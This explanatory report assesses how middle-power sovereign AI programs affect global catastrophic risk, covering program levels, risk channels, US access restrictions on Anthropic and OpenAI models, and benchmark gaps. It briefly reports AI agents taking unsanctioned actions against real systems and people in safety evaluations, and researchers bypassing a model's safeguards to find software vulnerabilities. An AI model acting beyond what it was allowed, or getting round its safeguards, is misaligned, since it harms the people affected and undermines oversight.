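# Do middle-power sovereign AI programs raise or lower global catastrophic risk?

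## What is a sovereign AI program, and how could it affect the risk of a global catastrophe?

A sovereign AI program is a state-backed effort to put AI models, the computing power that runs them, or both under national control. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and governments elsewhere have begun to pay for alternatives. In its index of these projects, the Washington think tank CNAS counted 67 countries and the European Union as backers by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023 (CNAS 2026). Of the countries in the index, 40 percent back only one project.

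*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) lists the usual motives for sovereign AI programs as national security, economic growth and the wish for systems that fit local languages and cultures, with a worry about dependence behind all three. The list does not include global catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that does severe harm worldwide. But a program that trains or releases powerful models can change that risk, intentionally or not.

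Joshi defines sovereign AI strictly, as a nation's ability to design, develop and govern AI independently, with its own infrastructure, data and talent. No middle power comes close to meeting that definition. Chatham House, a London institute, argues in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) that even the US and China can't be fully self-sufficient, because the supply chains run through too many countries. Sovereignty is therefore a matter of degree, and a state can have a good deal of control over its models but almost none over its chips.

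### Who counts as a middle power

Everyone counts Japan, Germany and Canada as middle powers, but definitions differ on other countries. Chatham House defines middle powers by ambition, as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Foundation for American Innovation, define them by capacity, as countries that have significant institutions and industry but cannot develop frontier AI. Unlike the least developed nations, these countries have working economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform.

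Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, object that a test of economic advancement leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the sample. They instead define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or regulation. Their threshold for "frontier" comes from a Californian law and covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Peru qualifies as a middle power under this definition. France and Canada also qualify, but only as boundary cases, since Mistral and Cohere both train general-purpose models that fall below the threshold.

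All three definitions include only states that fall short of the frontier, so a state would stop being a middle power if its most ambitious program succeeded. That makes them awkward for a question about risk. It is safer to define a middle power as any state other than the United States and China with enough money, skill or industry to affect how people build, use or govern AI.

### Four levels of program

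The cheapest kind of program adapts an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. A team downloads the model and trains it further on local languages, laws or values. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed costs for one such project, although its sponsor was the company Thomson Reuters, not a state. At most three dozen technical staff adapted Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model, in three months. The final training run cost less than $450,000, and the whole effort, including staff and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million.

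The average score across their benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3, a change a government might want to make to a Chinese model. The coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, compared with 57.4 for Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues call the result frontier performance, which is fair for legal and tax work as of mid-2026 but clearly not for coding. They also had no control over the data used to train the original Qwen model, and they still depended on other people's hardware.

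A state can go further and run models on hardware it controls, regardless of who trained them. This is called inference sovereignty, since running a trained model is known as inference. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that "a government that controls the weights controls the capability", because it no longer depends on a vendor that could change its terms or go out of business. This is true of a model the government already has, but less true of future models or of chips. Joshi notes that American firms supplied all 38,000 processors in India's national facility. A supplier state, meaning one whose government can grant or stop access, can refuse the next shipment.

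Fast-followers train their own models but aim to stay a fixed time behind the frontier. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, favours a version of this, with sovereign models below the frontier as a baseline and varied import deals for the strongest systems. *Against Comparative Advantage* defends national models by analogy with POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker that defied comparative advantage. By 1981 the World Bank was calling it the most efficient in the world. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a steel mill that catches up stays competitive for years, whereas a fast-follower in AI has to keep spending to avoid falling further behind.

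A sovereign AI program could also try to train a frontier model. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that this would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half, $275–300 billion, would go on about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, which would draw five to six gigawatts of power. No single middle power could afford this, so Leicht sketches a coalition with the European Union, Canada and Australia at its core, and leaves readers free to take the sketch as a plan or as proof that the idea is absurd. By comparison, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an expected $700 billion or more of capital spending by five American technology companies in 2026 alone.

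The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful. It proposes that "bridge powers" pool data, talent and infrastructure, and bet on research that does not require matching American scale. Leicht argues, plausibly, that such bets are unlikely to succeed because if a cheaper route to the frontier exists, a laboratory with far more computing power will probably find it first.

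### The catastrophes at issue

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines catastrophic and existential risks as those with major consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse. One example is misuse that kills on a mass scale. Schwab and colleagues describe AI that significantly increases the ability of states or private groups to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. Minor precursors already exist. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies biological and chemical dangers as malicious use and loss of control as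 a malfunction. The distinction matters because protecting a model from theft does not stop it from misbehaving while its owner is using it.

A third possibility is war between major powers, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says AI could cause in several ways. Automated weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis. AI capability is harder to measure than a stock of planes or missiles, so each side may believe it would win. A government may also fear that a rival's AI will soon neutralize its nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines or stopping its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such systems. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear could make states quick to use force even if it is unjustified.

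The remaining danger is that one state seizes lasting power over others, or that a faction does so within a state. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, could become a de facto world government if progress then accelerated sharply enough. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that, with AI that powerful, a single corrupt official or a successful coup could turn the United States into an autocracy.

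### Six ways a program could change the risk

A sovereign program can act on these dangers through six channels, and every one of them can run in either direction.

1. The number of developers. Another laboratory training powerful models is another place for an accident or a theft, but states that pool their efforts may end up with fewer laboratories than they would have built apart.
2. The care each developer takes. A program that trails the leaders may skip tests to catch up, while one that lives on public money and has no market to win may have time for more of them.
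3. The spread of capabilities. Once a government publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can strip out the safeguards; a good model on guarded national servers might instead draw users away from weights that already circulate freely.
4. The pace of the leaders. New rivals could make American and Chinese laboratories hurry, or could slow them by competing for the same chips and researchers. Nor do researchers agree that slower is safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage blames rapid development for corner-cutting, whereas Sarah Kreps thinks that a long, ambiguous approach to AGI is itself dangerous because it gives states more time to miscalculate.
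5. The bargaining power of outsiders. A state with an alternative can press the leaders for safety measures, and it can also make threats. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists several that could push Washington into a joint project, among them threats to race faster with fewer precautions and to sell model weights to China.
6. The distribution of power. With strong AI in more hands, no single state can dominate the rest so easily, but more governments then hold a tool that a would-be autocrat could turn on their own citizens.

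Which channels matter depends largely on the level of the program. A ministry that spends $40 million adapting Qwen will not speed up OpenAI's work or add a new developer at the frontier. It affects risk through care (whether the adapted model keeps its safeguards) and spread (who can get hold of the model). A coalition that bought three million chips in an already tight market would affect all six channels. Much of the disagreement over whether sovereign AI is dangerous arises because people have different programs in mind.

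### Compared with what?

Even a well-specified program can raise or lower risk, depending on what the state would do without it. Forethought argues that the desirability of a multinational AGI project "depends on what the realistic alternatives are", and the same applies to national projects. A middle power has three realistic alternatives.

Suppose first that the state could count on access to American AI. A home-grown model would then add little that it could not already get, so there would be little benefit to weigh against any danger from an extra developer or an extra set of published weights. The best remaining argument for building one would concern power. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the strategy of allying with a superpower and hoping that it will still respect its partner's sovereignty after it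 has won a decisive advantage. Even with reliable access today, the state could not be sure that it would.

Washington can withdraw access to American AI models, as it did in June 2026 when an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models. Chatham House calls alignment with a superpower a bet that it will stay willing and able to provide access over the long term. A sovereign program protects against losing that access. A state without one might respond to a cut-off by starting a program in a hurry, with little testing, and a fair comparison has to include that risk. But a sovereign program can also provoke the restrictions it is meant to protect against. Brookings expects that even a carefully framed middle-power effort would provoke an American reaction, possibly through licence conditions on advanced chips.

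The third alternative is reliance on Chinese models. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for training another general-purpose model. Their availability also changes the safety comparison. If a country's citizens could otherwise have used American models through a service with safeguards, a fast-follower program that publishes its weights a year behind the frontier puts a new model into circulation that users can modify. The same program adds almost nothing to the spread of such models if those citizens would otherwise have downloaded an equally capable Chinese one, and the comparison then depends on which developer tested its model better.

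### What sovereignty debates leave out

Governments don't often make these comparisons with catastrophe in mind. In June 2026, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment brought together experts from industry, academia and civil society. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which sets out the meeting's conclusions, debates about AI sovereignty "rarely focus" on shared catastrophic threats. In many middle powers and emerging economies, the debates are about dependence, market concentration and geopolitical subordination, while large cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI agents seem remote or less pressing.

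This is the judgement of informed people, based on continuing research and one workshop, not a count of government documents. Schwab and colleagues did a count for the related subject of AI regulation, and their results are more mixed. Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting some uses, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the European Union requires developers to evaluate their models.

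This neglect makes it harder to trade access for safety commitments. Stanford FSI reports that commitments framed around catastrophic risk have little appeal in much of the world, where development comes first. It suggests that this could change if widely available models caused serious harm across borders, such as by disabling critical infrastructure. The June suspension did not bring about this change. American officials had acted out of concern about cybersecurity, and the episode drew attention to the models' capabilities, but the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch".

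## Why do allies doubt that they can rely on American AI?

The US government started to ration AI among friendly countries about a year and a half before talk of an American kill switch spread in June 2026.

### How the diffusion rule ranked America's friends

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement according to how far Washington trusted the buyer's country. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 allies and partners could buy without limit. The country list in ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* includes Japan, Germany and Canada, but not Poland or Portugal, both NATO members.

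Poland and Portugal fell into a middle tier with most of the world. Each country in that tier could buy roughly 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Companies that met American security standards could apply separately for up to 320,000 over two years. A third tier, which included China and Russia, could expect to be refused. Leicht estimates that a frontier project needs three million chips, so the basic cap would have covered less than 2 percent of one.

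The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not restrict open-weight models. One stated purpose was to keep frontier training in the United States.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The administration said the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that tracks sanctions and export controls. Two months later Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order that presented AI exports as a way to strengthen relationships with allies.

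However, Commerce never finished rescinding the rule. In May 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, although Commerce had stopped enforcing it. Officials circulated a draft replacement within the government for comment in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft would have required investment from foreign companies. By spring 2026, allied governments had to plan around an unenforced rule, an abandoned draft and a presidential promise of exports, which left them less certain of where they stood than they had been under the diffusion rule.

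### Nineteen days without Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic, one of the three leading American AI companies, announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to secure their own software. Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy (2026) writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that any relief allies felt at this lasted less than two weeks.

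On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to the selected organisations. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either version to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties.

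The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In his letter, Lutnick gave as his reason the fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could exploit the models (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic tested the Amazon technique and found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, allied users lost a product because of an ability they could also have got from a Chinese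 model.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter's legal basis to a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and to a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries. The law firm calls using that rule against every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

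It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls.

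Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard essay persuasively counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from compiled software, with difficulty, and the regulations still exclude compiled software from this kind of export. A customer with employees in Canada made a similar case against the government's authority in a lawsuit on 23 June.

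The legal point matters to allies because it affects how much Washington can switch off. Controls on chips and weights affect what a country can acquire in future, but a control on access can stop a service its hospitals and ministries already use. Mayer Brown allows for a narrower reading, in which Commerce was only trying to stop dangerous outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

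On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Those partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. American defenders had regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still working with officials to extend it to its international partners.

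### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI got similar treatment without a formal order. On 26 June, the day of the second letter, it announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, citing Bloomberg, put the number at 20, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from groups including "global partners who need them". Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

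Both episodes followed an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability, and the government helps to choose the partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it does not mention allies.

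The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it has not published it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. By early December, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would give such reviews a legal basis. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer, so the scheme is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June.

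The most important unknown for other governments is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with them, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. If the framework ruled out such arrangements, allies would lose early access and the models would lose an independent safety check.

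### What allied governments have said and done

Officials had doubts before the Fable shutdown. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the giant cloud companies. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) also cites a 2025 Canadian white paper, which warned that keeping data inside the country no longer guarantees control over it. The reason is the CLOUD Act, an American law that can compel American companies to hand over data from servers anywhere in the world.

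India instead moved closer to Washington by joining Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains, in February 2026. It joined on the last day of a summit where it had presented itself as a creator of AI. An American official described the agreement as a rejection of "weaponized dependency". Gupta calls it managed dependency, because India gained a place in a supply chain it does not control.

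Germany's National Security Council has decided to create an AI security institute. LawAI, a legal research organisation, interprets the decision as mainly about how advanced models affect German cybersecurity, though one official has since suggested a broader role. The institute would tell the government which systems depend on which models and give Washington a technical counterpart to deal with when concerns next arise, but it would not protect Germany from being cut off from American AI.

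Leicht thought that people abroad who protested or tried to negotiate over Fable had misunderstood the event by assuming that something so harmful to them must have been about them.

### Abandonment, entrapment and chokepoints

The political scientist Glenn Snyder explained this worry among allies in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). A member of an alliance risks abandonment, in which its ally fails to give support it was counting on, and entrapment, in which the ally drags it into a conflict over interests it does not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that commits itself more firmly gives its ally less reason to leave, but also more freedom to start conflicts.

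A state fears abandonment more when it depends heavily on an ally and when that ally's promise is vague. Allies depend heavily on the United States for AI, and it has made them hardly any promises about access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable without warning or contractual remedy. Snyder thought that America's Cold War allies had fairly little reason to fear abandonment, because the United States had to defend Western Europe for its own sake. It has no comparable need to ensure that an ally such as Portugal has the newest AI model.

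A country that runs its ministries on American technology companies' servers also risks entrapment, because it shares some of the danger of a war that it did not choose. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. In March, Gupta reports, Iran named 18 technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, as legitimate military targets.

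A government that fears abandonment naturally moves closer to its ally, as India did, but this makes entrapment more likely. Becoming less dependent reduces both risks, so even a government that trusts Washington fairly well has a reason to want some AI of its own.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or to shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their best-known example of a chokepoint is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. In AI, the CLOUD Act makes the panopticon effect possible, and the June letter was a use of the chokepoint effect.

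Using a chokepoint gives everyone who depends on the hub a reason to look for another route, whether or not they were the target. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because of the same worry about American GPS. In June, RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework leaves out open models, so the framework does nothing to prevent that shift.

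It is hard to predict how many customers will leave. Governments have complained about financial sanctions for years, yet their banks still use dollars. Switching AI models is far easier than switching currencies, since a company can often send its requests to another provider with modest changes to its software. But the alternatives to American models are weaker, so a customer who needs the best model has no substitute.

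Which alternative customers choose when they leave American AI matters for catastrophic risk. A government that switches to an open-weight model so that the provider can't cut off its access also escapes the provider's monitoring. Allies often see the provider's control over a model as a risk, while safety researchers see that same control as a safeguard.

### Why a domestic motive makes promises harder to believe

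No concession from Ottawa or Berlin could have prevented the June shutdown, because nothing either had done caused it. Leicht writes that Washington cut allies off as "mere collateral damage" of a domestic cybersecurity decision, and that officials chose export controls because these were the strongest tool available at short notice. Coercion would have left the allies some control over the outcome, because a state that coerces another also promises not to carry out its threat if the target complies.

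The motive may have been even more domestic. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since early 2026 over the company's limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the export controls were a way to punish the company and that the model had not frightened anyone. The restrictions on OpenAI, which had no such conflict with the government, are evidence against that explanation, or at least against its being the whole explanation. Allies have reason to worry without knowing which explanation is true. If access can depend on a dispute between an American company and an American president, an ally could lose it despite good relations with both.

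An access guarantee, a binding promise to keep a technology available, works only if it influences the decision when someone wants to break it. The legal form of the June letter is discouraging because it applied the same licence requirement to Britain and China, which the diffusion rule had treated differently. The letter came ten days after the president had signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing. Leicht concludes that no ally can truly rely on an administration that acts this way, whatever its economic incentives. Some constraints may return, since WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight after the Democrats' gains in November (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). But the value of a promise would still depend heavily on who holds power in Washington.

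Allies would also have reason to doubt a more predictable administration, because a supplier sometimes ought to cut off access. If a model turned out to help people make biological weapons, the safest response might be to withdraw it everywhere within hours, without first consulting allied governments. Even Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which objected to the June order, says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. A sensible guarantee of access therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and the supplier will normally decide what counts as one. Published criteria and a right for allied experts to see the evidence would narrow the exception but could not eliminate it.

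### The case for relying on American AI anyway

Allies' losses in June were limited. Fable had been on sale for three days, too short for anyone to have built much around it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted twelve days. Woodward and Rogoyski take the danger of dependence seriously but describe it as a future one, because most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic security failings that a country can fix without a frontier model.

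American companies also have strong commercial reasons to keep foreign customers. Anthropic's deal with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm, covers 50,000 employees in 56 countries. A government that wants American AI to dominate world markets has a reason to preserve those contracts. Both companies worked with officials from the start to get their models back on sale. Leicht is pessimistic about the administration but still thinks access deals and mutual dependence are the allies' best option.

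These are good reasons to expect a future cut-off to be short, but weaker reasons to expect that there won't be one, since the companies wanted the revenue in June too and that did not stop the letter. Commercial pressure is also likely to matter least for the most capable models. Winter-Levy expects that if progress accelerates, security agencies will push to restrict systems with far greater military and hacking abilities than Mythos, and lost sales would then matter little compared with a perceived threat to national security.

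A three-week delay is tolerable for a coding assistant but could be disastrous for a team defending a power grid during an attack. The June episode therefore gives allies a better reason to keep a substitute running on their own hardware than to spend $500 billion on matching the frontier, provided the substitute is good enough to do the work when they need it.

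## What are middle powers building, and how far behind the frontier is it?

A substitute for American AI needs a capable model and the hardware to run it, and so far governments have mostly bought hardware. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 184 government-backed projects as of June 2026. Of these, 59 percent are infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 percent are models and 9 percent are datasets.

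Investment is concentrated in far fewer countries than projects are. Ten countries make up roughly 90 percent of the disclosed total, and two of them, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), make up nearly two-thirds. Few of the other countries have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. These figures are rough because CNAS adds together announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so a government that announces large plans can rank above one that is building more but disclosing less.

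More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies take part in about half of all such projects. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Across both types of project, the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, but these projects can still run on chips bought from Nvidia. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

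### The main programs

The table gives an example of public spending in each of four countries. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, an independent ranking on which the best American model scores 65.

| Country | Public money and chips | Leading model and score | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €25 million for Adastra2, part of a national supercomputer, with 112 AMD chips | Mistral Large 4 (26) | American chips and servers |
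| UAE | $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | K2 Horizon (18) | Nvidia chips and Oracle's cloud service |
| South Korea | About $350 million for a contest between developers, with 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the last three | Solar Pro 4 (14) | Nvidia chips |
| India | 38,000 processors in a national facility | Sarvam 105B (no score yet) | American processors |

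The UAE publishes more about its models than almost anyone. In September 2026, MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, launched K2 Horizon, a set of six models, and committed to releasing the code and training data as well as the weights (MBZUAI 2026). In January, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras had jointly announced an earlier model, K2 Think V2, as a milestone for the UAE's technological sovereignty. Saudi Arabia depends on American chips too. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain, the Saudi state AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips.

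South Korea is using an elimination contest to develop a sovereign AI model. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that the government announced in June 2025 that it wanted a model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign laboratory. Fifteen groups applied and five were selected. Roughly every six months, judges rank the teams, drop the weakest and give its resources to the others. Benchmarks count for 40 percent of the score, expert review for 35 percent and user testing for 25 percent.

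The rules on foreign technology are strict. The government disqualified Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, for using parts of Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound, even though it had developed the main language model itself. Motif Technologies, which had fewer than 30 staff and $17 million in funding, replaced it. In August 2026 Motif 3 had the best benchmark results of the four remaining models but came last overall because both the experts and the users ranked it lowest. Kan and colleagues complain, with some reason, that the judging was opaque. Users knew whose model they were testing, and experts scored vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". The three survivors will share the 1,000 chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026).

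The Korean contest is tiny compared with the country's plans for data centres. In July 2026 South Korea announced a $919 billion investment to build 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic or OpenAI to buy much of this capacity, but Korea could use it to expand its own program quickly if it had to. Korea would still need Nvidia's chips, because its own chip designers are well behind.

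India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. India, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan are among the few places with programs already operating in compute, models and data, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). European public projects tend to be smaller. One of the European Union's "AI Factories", a health project in Spain, has a budget of $97 million for a supercomputer and support services.

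Canada's main developer, Cohere, sells models that companies can run privately on their own systems, and a recent deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha has expanded its role in Europe (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). Cohere's Command A+ scores only 6 on the Artificial Analysis index.

Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. About 40 percent of the model projects in the CNAS index now start from scratch. Two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026.

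None of these programs has added a developer at the frontier, so for now they affect catastrophic risk mainly through care and spread.

### Measuring the gap

The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 65, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46. The best score for a middle power appears to be the 26 that Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page lists for France's Mistral Large 4. Raschka's breakdown by category lists that model at 40.6 for knowledge work but only 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

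The gap looked much smaller in August. Edaily, a Korean news outlet, reported scores of 47 for Motif 3 and 42 for Solar Pro 4 on an earlier version of the index, and Money Today (2026) put the best American model at 63. Solar Pro 4 scored two-thirds as high as the leading model in August and scores about a fifth as high now. The leaders have improved since, but most of the change probably comes from harder tests, several of which require a model to complete long tasks on its own. Motif 3 has no score on the new version, so its August result may be a poor guide to how it would do on such tasks.

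Developers' own descriptions are an even worse guide. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* calls the largest K2 Horizon model "competitive with closed frontier models" on tests of long tasks and tool use, but the model's independent score is 18.

The gap is harder to express in months. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the closed frontier in 2026. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag of open models at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

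Comparing Mistral Large 4 with MiniMax M3, a Chinese model that tied for the best open-weight score in June, gives a rough estimate of how far behind Mistral is (Artificial Analysis, 2026). MiniMax M3 scores 19 on the new index. Mistral Large 4 beat that score when it came out in October, so it was probably at most about four months behind the best open-weight models. Because those models also trail the closed frontier, Mistral's total lag is roughly eight months to a little over a year. K2 Horizon came out a month earlier and scores slightly below MiniMax M3, so it was probably about as far behind.

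A model several months behind the frontier can lack an ability altogether. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in widely used software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average. The gap was narrower on a simulated company network, where Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen those models' full ability.

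This matters to a government that wants a fallback for cyber defence. A model that finds only the simpler vulnerabilities in a power company's software could miss the ones that an attacker with a frontier model would use. Even if Large 4 is the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, as Mistral says, it may not be good enough for defenders.

### Catching up gets cheaper, but keeping up does not

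Training a frontier model costs two to three and a half times more each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months.

If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a country needs about 21 percent (2^(−18/8)) of the original developer's compute to match a model that is 18 months old. The share is about 8 percent if the halving time is five months and 41 percent if it is fourteen months.

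If the original training run cost $1 billion and chip prices haven't changed, the follower pays about $210 million. Over the same 18 months, the cost of a frontier run has risen to between $2.8 billion and $6.5 billion, so the follower spends 3 to 7 percent of what the leader does. This is why many governments can afford a fairly good model.

But $210 million only covers matching one old model. To stay 18 months behind, the follower has to match a newer and more expensive model every year. Better methods keep its costs at a small fraction of the leader's, but they still grow as fast as the leader's, to $420–735 million a year later and $840 million to $2.6 billion the year after that.

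Leicht points out that this could make fast-following unsustainable, because most AI revenue may go to frontier developers. A follower would then face rising costs without the income that pays for them in the United States. Followers can save money by distilling a stronger model, but only while they have access to it.

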